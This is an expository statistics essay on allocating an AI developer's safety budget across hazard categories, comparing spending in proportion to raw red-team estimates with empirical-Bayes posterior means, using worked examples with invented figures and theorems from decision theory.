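# Dividing a Fixed Safety Budget Across Hazard Categories: Posterior-Mean Allocation Compared With Raw Red-Team Estimates

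## The budget problem and the two rules

Companies that build large AI models spend money to keep those models from causing harm or helping people cause it. The money pays for filters that block dangerous requests, further safety training, and staff who watch for abuse. It never covers everything, so a developer has to divide it among hazard categories, realistically about ten, which are classes of harm that the developer tests for and can spend money to reduce. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, has sections on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research, child safety, self-harm, election integrity, influence campaigns, prompt injection (hijacking a model by planting text in what it reads), and misbehaviour that starts with the model itself.

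Suppose the developer has an estimate of how much good more spending would do in each category, with a standard error that measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. The simplest rule divides the budget using these estimates unchanged. The other rule first moves each estimate toward the typical value across categories, and moves the least certain estimates the most. Statisticians have studied this adjustment, called shrinkage, since the 1950s. The closest formal treatment of shrinkage as a way to divide money is *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (Moon, 2026), an economics paper about government policies such as job training and food stamps. Red-team data differ from policy studies in important ways, so applying the paper's approach to them requires an argument at each step.

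### From a red-team estimate to a net benefit

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model cause or assist harm. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, practitioners aim to cover a system's whole "harm surface" and sort their attacks by type of risk. Results therefore tend to come category by category. A red-team estimate is the resulting number for a category's risk. It is most often an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or another AI model) decides produced the harmful behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on attackers' goals and means, and on what counts as success. They also argue that comparisons between such rates often fail for reasons unrelated to sample size.

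Sampling error alone can be large. If testers make 100 independent attempts to get help with fraud and 20 succeed, the estimated success rate is 20% with a standard error of 4 percentage points, a fifth of the estimate. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that violate its usage policy. That margin is almost a quarter of the 1.24% failure rate. The figure pools all policy areas, and a single area, with fewer prompts, would have a wider margin.

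To decide how much to spend on a category, the developer needs to know, besides the level of risk, how often the harm would occur outside the laboratory, how severe it is, and how much each unit of spending would reduce it. In the fraud example, suppose (the figures are invented) that criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, 20% succeed, and each success costs the victims $2,600. The yearly harm is then $26 million. A better filter that costs $1 million and halves the success rate would avert $13 million of harm, leaving $12 million after the cost of the filter, or $12 for each dollar spent. The net benefit, here $12 per dollar, is the harm averted by one more unit of spending on a category, minus the cost of that unit.

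Now suppose that attackers attempt 1,000 cyberattacks a year, that 40% succeed, and that each success does $100,000 of damage. The yearly harm is larger, at $40 million. But if the best available measure costs $1 million and only lowers the success rate to 38%, it averts $2 million of damage, for a net benefit of $1 per dollar spent. Cyberattack has the higher success rate and total damage, but spending the next $1 million there does less good.

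Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated the effect of ignoring this distinction. When a manager funded risks according to simple scores such as probability times impact, the scores achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction that the best allocation gave for the same money. Scoring by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the very smallest budgets. Cox's risks were independent and the measures against them did not interact, conditions that favour simple scores. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, had already pointed out that working down a priority list does not maximise the benefit when risk reductions are uncertain and correlated. One filter that catches both fraud and phishing would be such a case. Moon avoids interactions by asking only about small changes to existing spending,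 for which interactions are negligible.

The conversion to net benefit also adds error. In the fraud example, the success rate has a sampling error of one fifth, which carries over to the $13 million and becomes 2.6 dollars per dollar. Guesses about the number of criminals, their takings and the quality of the filter add more error, for an assumed total standard error of 3. For many real hazards, guesswork would probably account for most of the error, and the test report would not show it.

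### Three ways to divide the money

θ is a category's true net benefit, and x is its estimate. Under the plug-in rule, the developer treats the estimates as the true values and spends in proportion to x. Fraud, with an estimate of 12, gets twelve times as much as cyberattack, with an estimate of 1, and a category with an estimate at or below zero gets nothing. Under the posterior-mean rule, the developer does the same with posterior means instead of raw estimates. A posterior mean is the expected value of θ given x, its error and whatever else is known about similar categories.

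Equal split gives every category the same amount without using the tests. It is a useful third point of comparison, partly because people tend toward it. When Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks, the participants spread the money more evenly than was optimal and gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival.

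Spreading a budget across categories makes sense because the first dollars spent in a category usually do the most good. If every dollar in a category did as much good as the one before it, the best plan would put the whole budget on the category with the highest expected net benefit. In Moon's framework, the best change in spending depends on how its size is limited. The best change concentrates on a single policy if the total number of dollars moved is capped, while it is exactly proportional to the expected net benefits if the cap is on the sum of the squared changes. Proportional spending is therefore a defensible convention, and because both rules follow it, they differ only in the estimates they use.

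### The optimizer's curse

Raw estimates become a problem when somebody acts on the highest ones. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, because the highest estimate tends to be the one with the largest upward error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that selection creates it even when every individual estimate is unbiased.

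More options make it worse. For ten, the expected maximum is about 1.54 standard errors, and for thirty about two, a figure that appears in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on the subject. Real differences between the options make it milder. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values of three options lie one standard error apart, and at 0.21 when they lie two apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 73% to 92% over the same range. (The 2006 paper had printed 0.22 and 0.05 for the disappointment, because of a mistake in the simulation. The curse turned out to be stronger and more persistent than its discoverers first reported.)

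A developer who follows the plug-in rule funds more than one category, but still gives extra money to the categories most favored by chance errors in the estimates.

If all estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest one is still the best bet, even if the estimate is inflated and the chooser is disappointed afterwards. A reader's comment under the online essay gives an example where unequal noise leads to the wrong choice. Ten boxes hold gold coins. The first holds 50, and its label is exact. The other nine hold 45 each, but someone has added the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die to the number on each label, so the labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who takes the labels at face value opens the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of the 50 in the first box.

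Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions of a test with the true value held fixed. The developer, however, has the test results and doesn't know the true values, so the developer needs the average true value given those results, which is the posterior mean. If the prior is correct, selecting the highest posterior mean leads to no disappointment on average.

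### The normal model

The standard way to compute posterior means assumes that

x = θ + error,

where the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and noise variance σ², the square of the standard error. The true values themselves vary from category to category. Their distribution, before anyone looks at a category's own estimate, is the prior, here also normal, with mean m and variance τ². The posterior mean is then

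m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] (x − m).

The fraction in brackets is the shrinkage factor, the weight that a category's own estimate keeps. The rest of the weight goes to the prior mean. (A "high" shrinkage factor thus means little shrinkage, an awkward piece of usage.)

Fraud has x = 12 and a standard error of 3, so σ² = 9. Suppose net benefits across categories average m = 6 with variance τ² = 9. The shrinkage factor is 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5, and the posterior mean is 6 + 0.5 × (12 − 6) = 9. Fraud is still estimated to be above average, but by 3 instead of 6. With a standard error of 1, the factor would be 0.9 and the posterior mean 11.4. With a very large standard error, the posterior mean would be close to 6 whatever the test had found. If this happened in every category and all had the same prior mean, the posterior-mean rule would become an equal split.

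### Where the prior comes from

Another reader of the same essay objected that it is far from obvious what prior to use. A developer doesn't know the values of m and τ² in advance. Empirical Bayes estimates them from the whole set of estimates, then computes posterior means as if they were known.

The idea goes back to Robbins (1956), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, who considered a statistician who faces the same kind of estimation problem many times, with true values drawn from an unknown prior, and never learns any of those values. For counts that follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, Robbins showed that the posterior mean can be estimated from the observed counts alone, without knowing the prior. For a case with count x, it is approximately (x + 1) times the number of cases with count x + 1, divided by the number with count x. If true rates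 average 10 with a variance of 1, the correct posterior mean has one eleventh of the expected squared error of the raw count. However, the formula needs many cases. With ten categories, hardly any two will share a count, so a developer has to assume a shape for the prior, such as the normal, and estimate only its mean and spread.

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, supplied the reasoning for that case. Noisy estimates are more spread out than the true values because the errors add variance. In the normal model, the estimates have variance τ² + σ², so subtracting a known σ² from their observed variance gives an estimate of τ². Stein proved that with three or more unknown means and independent errors of known size, some shrinkage estimator of this kind has a smaller total expected squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are.

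In the boxes-of-coins test, the nine uncertain labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The noise in each label is the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, which has a variance of 66.5. That leaves only about 5 for true differences between the boxes, so the shrinkage factor is 5/71.5, or 0.07. The posterior mean of the box marked 60 is therefore 49.4, and the chooser correctly takes the sure 50, since the other eight labels show that the boxes hardly differ and make a true value of 60 hard to believe.

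Stein also warned that shrinkage reduces the total error but increases the error for some components. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and an outlier at 4. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, shrinkage lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and reduced the error in all nine ordinary cases, but it nearly doubled the outlier's error, from 1.08 to 2.04. A developer using shrinkage would therefore tend to underfund a hazard category worth far more than the rest.

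### Regret

Squared error is a measure of how good the estimates are, and the developer cares about harm averted. The yardstick for that is regret. It takes as its standard the oracle, an imagined planner who knows the true prior, though not the true value of any category, and who spends on the basis of the correct posterior means:

regret of a rule = expected benefit of the oracle's allocation − expected benefit of the rule's allocation.

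The expectation is over both the true values and the errors in the estimates. The oracle also misallocates some of the budget because it relies on the same noisy test results, so regret measures only the loss that better use of those results would have avoided.

Moon proved that the regret of empirical Bayes shrinks toward zero as the number of policies grows, while that of the plug-in rule may not. Moon's application has 127 policies, whereas a developer has ten categories. The proof also assumes unbiased estimates with known noise variances and independent errors. Red-team estimates may contain shared error, which moves the estimates of several categories together, for example because the same attack team or judge worked on all of them. Subtracting the noise variance from the observed spread then no longer gives the right τ², and an error common to every category shifts the estimated prior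 mean along with the estimates. Under what conditions does spending in proportion to posterior means avert more harm than spending in proportion to the raw estimates?

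## When the two rules differ, and by how much

The comparison is simplest when the developer already knows the prior. The posterior-mean rule is then the same as the oracle's rule and has no regret, so any gap between the two rules is a loss from acting on raw estimates. That loss can range from zero to most of the benefit that the tests make possible, depending mainly on whether some estimates are much noisier than others.

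### Why posterior means are enough

Moon considers a planner who already spends money on n policies and may change each amount slightly. For a developer, the policies are hazard categories. Write v₁ for the change in spending on category 1 and θ₁ for its net benefit per dollar, and so on up to category n. Small changes raise the total benefit by

θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … + θₙvₙ.

The planner sees the estimates and then picks the changes. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected gain, given the estimates, is

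p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ,

where p₁ is the posterior mean of category 1. Nothing else about the unknown values enters. Two categories with a posterior mean of 5 deserve the same treatment even if the developer is nearly certain about one and guessing about the other. Noise matters because it changes the posterior means, and Moon's planner has no further aversion to it. This step doesn't require independent errors either. With correlated errors, the posterior mean of one category depends on the estimates for the others and is harder to compute, but the planner still needs only the posterior means.

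Moon calculates each θ by multiplying the benefit to the people affected by a weight for how much their welfare counts, then subtracting the net cost multiplied by the value of a dollar in the budget. The planner knows both multipliers, so analysts can report posterior mean benefits and costs and leave the value judgements to the planner. A red team could do the same for its management. The analysts do need standard errors, because they could not shrink an estimate of unknown precision even if they knew the prior exactly.

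It is more reasonable to assume known weights for food stamps than for hazards. A developer is often unsure how many attacks will happen and how much damage each will do, and the net benefit depends on the product of the two. Suppose there will be either 10,000 attacks costing $1,000 each or 90,000 attacks costing $9,000 each, with equal probability. The expected damage is $410 million, but multiplying the average number of attacks by the average cost gives only $250 million. So the developer needs the posterior mean of the whole net benefit, which differs from the result of shrinking the attack success rate and multiplying it by best guesses for everything else.

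Economists often rank policies by the ratio of benefit to net cost, but Moon explains why subtraction works better under uncertainty. Some policies pay for themselves, so their net cost is close to zero. For example, a fraud filter might have a benefit of 1 and a net cost, after savings on refunds, that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The ratio is then either 10 or 1.1, with an average of 5.6, although the benefit divided by the average cost is only 2. If the cost can lie arbitrarily close to zero, the expected ratio may be infinite or may not exist. The expected difference is just the benefit minus the average cost, or 0.5. Subtraction is also more practical because a planner can decide how much to pay up front, but can't fix net spending in advance when it depends on unknown savings.

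The expected gain is linear, so doubling every change doubles the gain. There is no best change unless something limits the size of the changes, and the type of limit determines the rule.

- An L1 limit caps the total number of dollars moved, |v₁| + … + |vₙ| ≤ 1. No dollar can earn more than the largest posterior mean (in absolute value), so the whole change goes to that one category.
- An L∞ limit caps each category separately, |v| ≤ 1. The planner raises spending by the full amount wherever the posterior mean is positive and cuts it by the full amount wherever it is negative. Only the signs matter.
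- An L2 limit caps the sum of squares, v₁² + … + vₙ² ≤ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gain cannot exceed √(p₁² + … + pₙ²), and it reaches that value only if the changes are proportional to the posterior means.

With posterior means of 4, 2 and −1, the L1 planner makes its entire change in the first category. The L∞ planner raises the first two categories equally and cuts the third by the same amount, and the L2 planner makes changes in the ratio 4 : 2 : −1. Under limits between these, the allocation gets "spikier", in Moon's word, as the limit approaches L1. A company rule that no team's budget may rise or fall by more than a set amount is an L∞ limit. The L2 limit has no such everyday counterpart, but it is a proxy for returns that diminish as a change gets larger.

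### Splitting a whole budget

Diminishing returns need explicit treatment once the developer divides an entire budget. Suppose that spending b on a category averts harm of

θ · ln(b).

One more dollar then averts θ/b, where b is the category's spending, so doubling the spending halves the good done by the next dollar. (θ here measures harm averted before subtracting the cost of the spending. Both rules spend the whole budget, so this cost doesn't affect the comparison.) The expected benefit is the sum of p · ln(b) over the categories, where p is each category's posterior mean. In the best split, the last dollar is expected to avert the same harm in every category, so p/b is the same for all of them. Each category's share of the budget is therefore its posterior mean divided by the sum of all posterior means. This is the proportional rule again, but it now applies to the whole budget and doesn't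 need an artificial limit on squared changes.

Logarithmic returns have some support beyond convenience. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt proposed them as a "law", in the loose sense of Moore's law, for areas with many separate problems to solve. One example is new US drug approvals, which grew roughly linearly while the resources devoted to them grew exponentially. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt derived the pattern from the assumption that the problems' difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with the benefit of solving them. If people solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total resources adds about the same benefit.

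Safety work could plausibly follow this pattern, with cheap filters stopping crude attempts and much more expensive measures stopping determined ones. Nobody has measured whether it does. Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to fail at the beginning and end of a field, and wherever a single discovery is worth far more than the rest. The first essay also mentions a count of leading contributors that fits logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in young ones. With square-root returns, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the posterior means, so the money is more concentrated than with logarithmic returns.

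A different loss function leads to a different rule. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, studied governments that send cash to poor households whose incomes they can only predict. θ is the household's gap below the poverty line, and the loss from a transfer t is (θ − t)², so overpaying counts as a mistake as well as underpaying. For hazards, θ would be the amount of money that a category needs. Given the estimates, the expected loss is

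(p − t)² + posterior variance.

The transfer doesn't affect the variance, so posterior means are again sufficient, even though this objective isn't linear. The best transfer to a category with posterior mean p is p − λ, or nothing if p is below λ. The cutoff λ is the same for every category and is set to keep spending within the budget. With posterior means of 3, 5 and 7 and a budget of 6, the cutoff is 3 and the categories get 0, 2 and 4. Proportional shares would be 1.2, 2 and 2.8.

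If overspending is harmless and only the shortfall counts, posterior means are no longer enough to set the allocation. A category that certainly needs 5 and one that needs 0 or 10 with equal probability both have a posterior mean of 5. After the developer has spent 5 on each, the certain category needs nothing more, while the uncertain one has an expected shortfall of 2.5, so the next dollar should go there. Yamin analyses this one-sided loss separately and finds that the planner must equalise expected remaining gaps across recipients, which requires knowing more about the posterior distribution than its mean. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026), a review of the theory of policy choice, describes another case in which the mean is not enough. A planner who minimises average squared regret also penalises variation in regret, and so, when deciding whether to adopt a policy, generally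 does best to adopt it in part.

### When shrinkage changes the allocation

In the normal model, p = m + k(x − m), where m is the prior mean and k = τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the shrinkage factor. Whether the two rules differ depends on m and on how k varies across categories.

If all estimates are equally noisy and the prior mean m is zero, every posterior mean is the same multiple of its raw estimate. The order, signs and ratios of the estimates don't change, so the two rules give identical allocations under any of Moon's three limits. When a developer only moves money within a fixed total, the changes must add up to zero. Under an L2 limit, the best such change for each category is proportional to its posterior mean minus the average posterior mean. With equal noise, shrinkage multiplies all these differences by the same k, whatever the prior mean, so a developer making small transfers between equally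 well-tested categories can use the raw estimates.

This works only because the limit fixes the overall size of the change. Suppose instead that returns diminish, so that a change v in one category gains θv − v²/2. The best change is v = p, but under the plug-in rule the developer chooses v = x. With m = 0, the expected gain is (k − ½)x², which is negative if k is below one half, meaning that the noise variance exceeds the variance of the true values. Acting on the raw estimates is then worse than leaving spending alone, even though every change goes in the right direction. Yamin's threshold rule also responds to the size of the estimates. If the needs of 3, 5 and 7 were raw estimates with m = 0 and k = 0.5, the posterior means would be 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and using them would change the allocation from 0, 2 and 4 to 1, 2 and 3.

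With equal noise and a positive prior mean, shrinkage preserves the order of the categories but moves their shares of a whole budget closer to equal. The earlier estimates were 12 for fraud and 1 for cyberattack. With m = 6 and k = 0.5 for both, the posterior means are 9 and 3.5, and fraud's share of a budget split between the two falls from 92% to 72%. An L1 planner would choose fraud either way. An L∞ planner might choose differently under the two rules, because shrinkage can change an estimate's sign. With the same m and k, a raw estimate of −2 has a posterior mean of 2, so the plug-in rule would cut a category that should get an increase.

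Unequal noise can also change the order of the categories. Fraud's estimate of 12 has a standard error of 3 and shrinks to 9. Under the same prior, an estimate of 11 with a standard error of 1 shrinks only to 10.5 and moves ahead of fraud. Shrinkage never carries an estimate past the prior mean, so two categories with the same prior can trade places only if both estimates are on the same side of it. When they do, the noisier category falls in rank if both are above the mean and rises if both are below it. A developer should therefore keep funding closer to the average for a category where minimal testing found little danger than for one where thorough testing found little danger.

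### The cost of unequal noise

The size of the loss is easy to calculate for an L2 limit, a prior mean of zero and many categories. A category's raw estimate x has variance s = τ² + σ² around zero, which differs between categories because the noise differs. The category's posterior mean is p = τ²x/s.

Under the posterior-mean rule, the expected gain is the square root of the sum of p². The average value of p² is τ⁴/s, and with many categories the sum will be close to its average. The gain is therefore about

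τ² · √(sum of 1/s).

Under the plug-in rule, the changes are the raw estimates divided by √(sum of x²), so the expected gain is the sum of p·x divided by √(sum of x²). The average of p·x is τ² and the average of x² is s, which gives a gain of about

n · τ² / √(sum of s).

Dividing the second gain by the first gives the efficiency of the plug-in rule, the fraction of the oracle's benefit that it achieves:

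efficiency = √(harmonic mean of s / arithmetic mean of s).

The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. It equals the arithmetic mean if all the values are the same and is lower otherwise, so under these conditions the loss comes entirely from differences in noise between categories. If τ² = 1 and the noise variance is 0.25 in half of the categories and 4 in the other half, the values of s are 1.25 and 5. Their harmonic mean is 2 and their arithmetic mean is 3.125, so the efficiency is √0.64 = 0.8. The posterior-mean rule achieves 71% of the benefit that a planner who knew every true value would achieve, and the plug-in rule achieves 57%.

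| Variance of true values (τ²) | Noise variances (σ²) | Plug-in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 in half of the categories, 4 in half | 80% |
| 16 | 0.25 in half, 4 in half | 99.5% |
| 1 | 0.25 in nine tenths, 4 in one tenth | 91% |
| 1 | 0.25 in nine tenths, 100 in one tenth | 35% |

A sixteenfold difference in noise variance reduces the benefit by a fifth when the true values are close together and by half a percent when they are far apart. A developer therefore can't tell from standard errors alone whether shrinkage is worth the trouble. The case to worry about is the last row of the table. Nine tenths of the categories there have good estimates, but the remaining tenth have standard errors ten times the typical true difference, and these account for most of the change in spending. This could happen when a developer enters a rough guess about a rare kind of attack alongside careful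 measurements of common ones.

The plug-in rule's efficiency depends as much on the limit on how the developer may move money as on the noise. Under an L∞ limit with a prior mean of zero, the allocation depends only on the signs of the estimates. Shrinkage doesn't change those signs, so the plug-in rule is fully efficient however unequal the noise. The rule does worst under an L1 limit. With a very large number of categories and the half-and-half split from the table's first row, the most extreme raw estimate almost always comes from the noisy half, where shrinkage reduces it to a fifth of its size. The oracle picks the most extreme estimate from the precise half, which shrinkage reduces only to four fifths. Since raw estimates in the noisy half are twice as spread out, the plug-in choice is worth half as much as the oracle's. The same estimates therefore give an efficiency of 50% under the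 L1 limit, 80% under L2 and 100% under L∞.

### A budget with six categories

In this example with invented figures, a developer divides a whole budget across six categories with logarithmic returns and a known prior (m = 4, τ² = 4). The developer has tested A, B and C thoroughly, with a noise variance of 1, and D, E and F only lightly, with a noise variance of 12. The shrinkage factor is 0.8 for A, B and C, and 0.25 for D, E and F.

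| Category | Estimate | Noise variance | Posterior mean | Plug-in share | Posterior-mean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 9% | 11% |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4.8 | 15% | 17% |
| C | 7 | 1 | 6.4 | 21% | 23% |
| D | 1 | 12 | 3.25 | 3% | 12% |
| E | 6 | 12 | 4.5 | 18% | 16% |
| F | 12 | 12 | 6 | 35% | 21% |

F has the highest estimate and gets more than a third of the money under the plug-in rule. Its share falls to 21% under the posterior-mean rule, slightly less than C's. B also overtakes E, and D, which looked almost worthless, moves slightly ahead of A.

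Write a for a category's share in the best split, c for its share under some other rule, and P for the sum of the posterior means. With logarithmic returns, the expected benefit lost by using the other rule is

P · [sum of a · ln(a/c)].

The size of the budget cancels out. The sum in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another, and it is zero only if the two sets are the same. For the plug-in shares it is 0.111. The plug-in rule therefore wastes about 10% of the budget, since cutting the budget by 10.5% and splitting the rest in the best way would cause the same loss (ln(1/0.895) is also 0.111).

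An equal split wastes only 3.4%, so in this example the developer would do better to ignore the estimates than to take them at face value. Half of the estimates are mostly noise, and the plug-in rule gives that noise full weight. This result won't hold in general, since more precise tests or larger true differences would favour the plug-in rule.

If each misplaced dollar is valued at what it would have earned in the best split, about two thirds of the loss comes from D, which gets a quarter of the money it should, and less than a third comes from the extra money for F. With logarithmic returns, underfunding a category causes more loss than overfunding one. The logarithm probably exaggerates this effect. If D's estimate had been zero, the plug-in rule would have given it nothing and the calculated loss would have been infinite, whereas a real category without a budget still benefits from general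 safety training. With square-root returns, the loss from giving a category nothing is finite, but the plug-in rule still puts 55% of the budget on F and wastes 12%, compared with 6% for an equal split. The result for this example therefore doesn't depend on the logarithm.

Small errors in the shares waste little of the budget under either curve. With logarithmic returns, the loss grows with the square of the error, so if every share is off by a tenth of its proper size, the developer wastes about half a percent of the budget. If shrinkage changes the shares only slightly, the developer can ignore it.

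### Two theorems about the plug-in rule

These calculations use particular priors and noise levels. Moon and Yamin proved two more general results against the plug-in rule, each of a different kind.

Moon's Proposition 5 holds that for each type of limit, from L1 to L∞, there is a distribution of true benefits and costs, with noise levels and planner's weights, for which the plug-in rule's shortfall from the oracle, scaled to the number of policies, stays above a fixed positive amount for every number of policies from four upward. The estimates are unbiased, normal and independent, with known noise variances that stay within fixed bounds. The true values have thin tails, and the planner's weights are finite. The shortfall is therefore not caused by extreme outliers or biased studies.

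For every limit except L1, Moon's example uses identical policies, each with a true net benefit of 2, and the estimates scatter around that value. The oracle increases spending on all of them, while a planner using the plug-in rule cuts any policy whose estimate happens to be negative. With an L∞ limit and a standard error of 2, the planner cuts 16% of the policies and achieves only 68% of the oracle's gain. Adding more policies doesn't help, because the same fraction gets the wrong sign. For the L1 limit, Moon uses a normal prior centred on zero and two noise levels, so the largest raw estimate tends to come from the noisier group, as in the 50% case above.

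Proposition 5 also covers the gain the planner expects. In another example, every policy has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1, so no change in spending does any good. With an L∞ limit and a standard error of 1, a planner using the plug-in calculation still expects an average gain of about 0.8 per policy, because the optimizer's curse applies to the whole budget.

The proposition shows that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Opocher makes a similar complaint about worst-case results in this literature, whose proofs often use degenerate examples that would be implausible in practice. Ten hazard categories with exactly equal net benefits would be such an example. The proposition also assumes that the noise never falls below some positive level. For a fixed set of policies, the plug-in rule approaches the best allocation if every study keeps growing. A developer who can run millions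 of automated attacks could come close to that for attack success rates, but more attacks would not reduce uncertainty about how often criminals will try or how much damage they will do.

Yamin proved that the plug-in rule is inadmissible, meaning that some other rule does at least as well for every possible set of true values and better for at least one. The result does not depend on a prior, so it avoids the objection that the example was hand-picked. It holds with as few as two households, and it assumes normal and independent errors with known variances, quadratic loss, transfers that can't be negative, a fixed budget, and true values within a bounded range, which may be very wide.

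The proof is by contradiction. On a bounded range, any admissible rule must agree with the best rule for some prior. Yamin then looks for a prior that could produce the plug-in rule:

1. Among households that receive money, plug-in transfers differ by exactly as much as the raw estimates do, because everyone has the same cutoff.
2. Under the best rule for a prior, transfers differ by exactly as much as the posterior means do.
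3. For the two rules to agree, differences in posterior means would have to equal differences in raw estimates wherever both households receive money. Posterior means are such smooth functions of the data that the equality would then have to hold for all possible estimates.
4. Posterior means can't leave the bounded range, but raw estimates can differ by any amount. No prior can satisfy the equality, so the plug-in rule is inadmissible.

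Yamin points out that Stein's theorem about total squared error doesn't settle the budget question, because better estimates don't automatically produce a better allocation when transfers must be nonnegative and fit the budget. Stein's result comes with an estimator, but Yamin's proof that the plug-in rule is inadmissible shows only that a better rule exists. It doesn't identify that rule or give the size of the improvement, which might be small. The plug-in rule is also inadmissible under the one-sided loss if the budget exceeds the poverty line but may fall short of the total gap.

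Neither theorem covers logarithmic returns, and neither shows that the posterior-mean rule beats the plug-in rule for every set of true values. Shrinkage toward a known prior helps on average over that prior, but it can still underfund an outlier category.

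## Few categories and correlated errors

A developer who doesn't know the prior has to estimate its mean m and variance τ² from the same ten or so numbers that need correcting. Moon's guarantee for this procedure assumes many policies and independent errors, and a developer probably has neither. Having few categories does less harm than one might expect, but shared errors are a more serious problem. A developer who ignores them can do worse with shrinkage than with the raw estimates.

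### Learning the prior from a handful of estimates

The earlier six-category example had estimates of 3, 5, 7, 1, 6 and 12, with a noise variance of 1 for the first three and 12 for the rest. Suppose the developer doesn't know that m = 4 and τ² = 4 and has to guess both from the estimates. Their average, 5.7, is the guess for m. Their variance is 14.3, and subtracting the average noise variance of 6.5 leaves 7.8 as the guess for τ². Both guesses are poor, and the second is almost twice the true value, but the resulting budget is still close to the oracle's. Category F gets 25% of the money, compared with 21% under the oracle's rule and 35% under the plug-in rule. With logarithmic returns, the developer wastes 0.6% of the budget, compared with 10% under the plug-in rule and 3.4% under an equal split.

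One invented data set proves little, but the reason for the good result is fairly general. The prior variance affects the allocation only through the shrinkage factors, which change slowly with it. Increasing the variance from 4 to 7.8 raises the factor from 0.8 to 0.89 for the well-tested categories and from 0.25 to 0.39 for the others.

James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, worked out how much a small set of estimates can gain. They considered p estimates with independent normal errors of variance 1, and multiplied every estimate by

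1 − (p − 2)/(sum of the squared estimates).

The total expected squared error of the raw estimates is p. After the adjustment it is

p − (p − 2)² · E[1/(p − 2 + 2K)],

where K is a Poisson random number whose mean is half the sum of the squared true values. With p ≥ 3, the amount subtracted is positive whatever the true values are. The error is only 2 if all the true values are zero, and it climbs back toward p as they move away from zero. With one or two estimates, no rule is at least as good as the raw estimates everywhere and better somewhere.

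This formula pulls the estimates toward zero, which makes little sense for hazards. A developer would instead apply it to the differences between the estimates and their average. Those differences must add up to zero, so J categories give only J − 1 independent differences. The formula therefore uses J − 1 in place of J, and the minimum number of categories rises from three to four.

If the true values follow a normal prior and all noise variances are equal, the price of not knowing that prior has a simple form. The oracle reduces the total squared error of the raw estimates by J · σ⁴/(τ² + σ²). The James–Stein formula, applied to the differences, reduces it by (J − 3) · σ⁴/(τ² + σ²). It therefore achieves a fraction

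1 − 3/J

of the possible improvement. That is 25% for four categories, 70% for ten, 90% for thirty and 98% for the 127 policies in Moon's application. Ten categories are few, but they are enough to get most of the benefit.

James and Stein also relaxed the assumptions of known noise variance and normal errors. If the variance has to be estimated from n degrees of freedom, the improvement is multiplied by n/(n + 2), a reduction of about a sixth for n = 10. If the errors aren't normal, a cautious version of the formula still beats the raw estimates when there are three or more of them and their errors are uncorrelated with finite fourth moments, although James and Stein gave no explicit version that they would recommend using. This matters for attack success rates near 0% or 100%, whose errors are far from normal.

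These results concern squared error, and Yamin's warning that better estimates don't automatically produce a better budget applies here too. Squared error is still a reasonable guide for a developer with logarithmic returns, because the loss from small mistakes in the budget shares is roughly a weighted sum of the squared mistakes.

### Moon's convergence rates

Moon proved two theorems directly about the loss from a spending rule. Both measure regret relative to the size of the available gain and cover the limits from L1 to L∞.

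Theorem 7 covers a planner who knows the shape of the prior, for example that it is normal, and estimates only its parameters. Regret then falls as 1/√J, up to logarithmic factors, under all of these limits. The theorem requires that the assumed shape is correct, that the tails are thin, and that the estimator's squared error falls as 1/J.

Theorem 10 drops the assumption about the prior's shape. The planner instead estimates the whole prior by nonparametric maximum likelihood, choosing the distribution that makes the observed estimates most probable. For an Lp limit with p ≥ 2, the bound on regret is proportional to (log J)³/√J. For p between 1 and 2, it is proportional to (log J)³/J^((p−1)/p), so at p = 1.5 it shrinks only as (log J)³/J^(1/3). At p = 1 the exponent is zero and the bound grows with J, so there is no guarantee. Moon's explanation is that nonparametric estimates are accurate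 on average across policies but not necessarily for any given policy, and under an L1 limit the planner spends on a single policy.

Neither theorem gives a number for ten categories, because the constants in front of the rates are unspecified. The rates do allow comparisons. Going from 127 policies to 10 multiplies 1/√J by 3.6. The factor (log J)³/√J is even less helpful, as it increases until J reaches about 400 and only then begins to fall. (That is a property of the bound. Actual regret may well fall much sooner, though Moon's own simulations start at 30 policies.)

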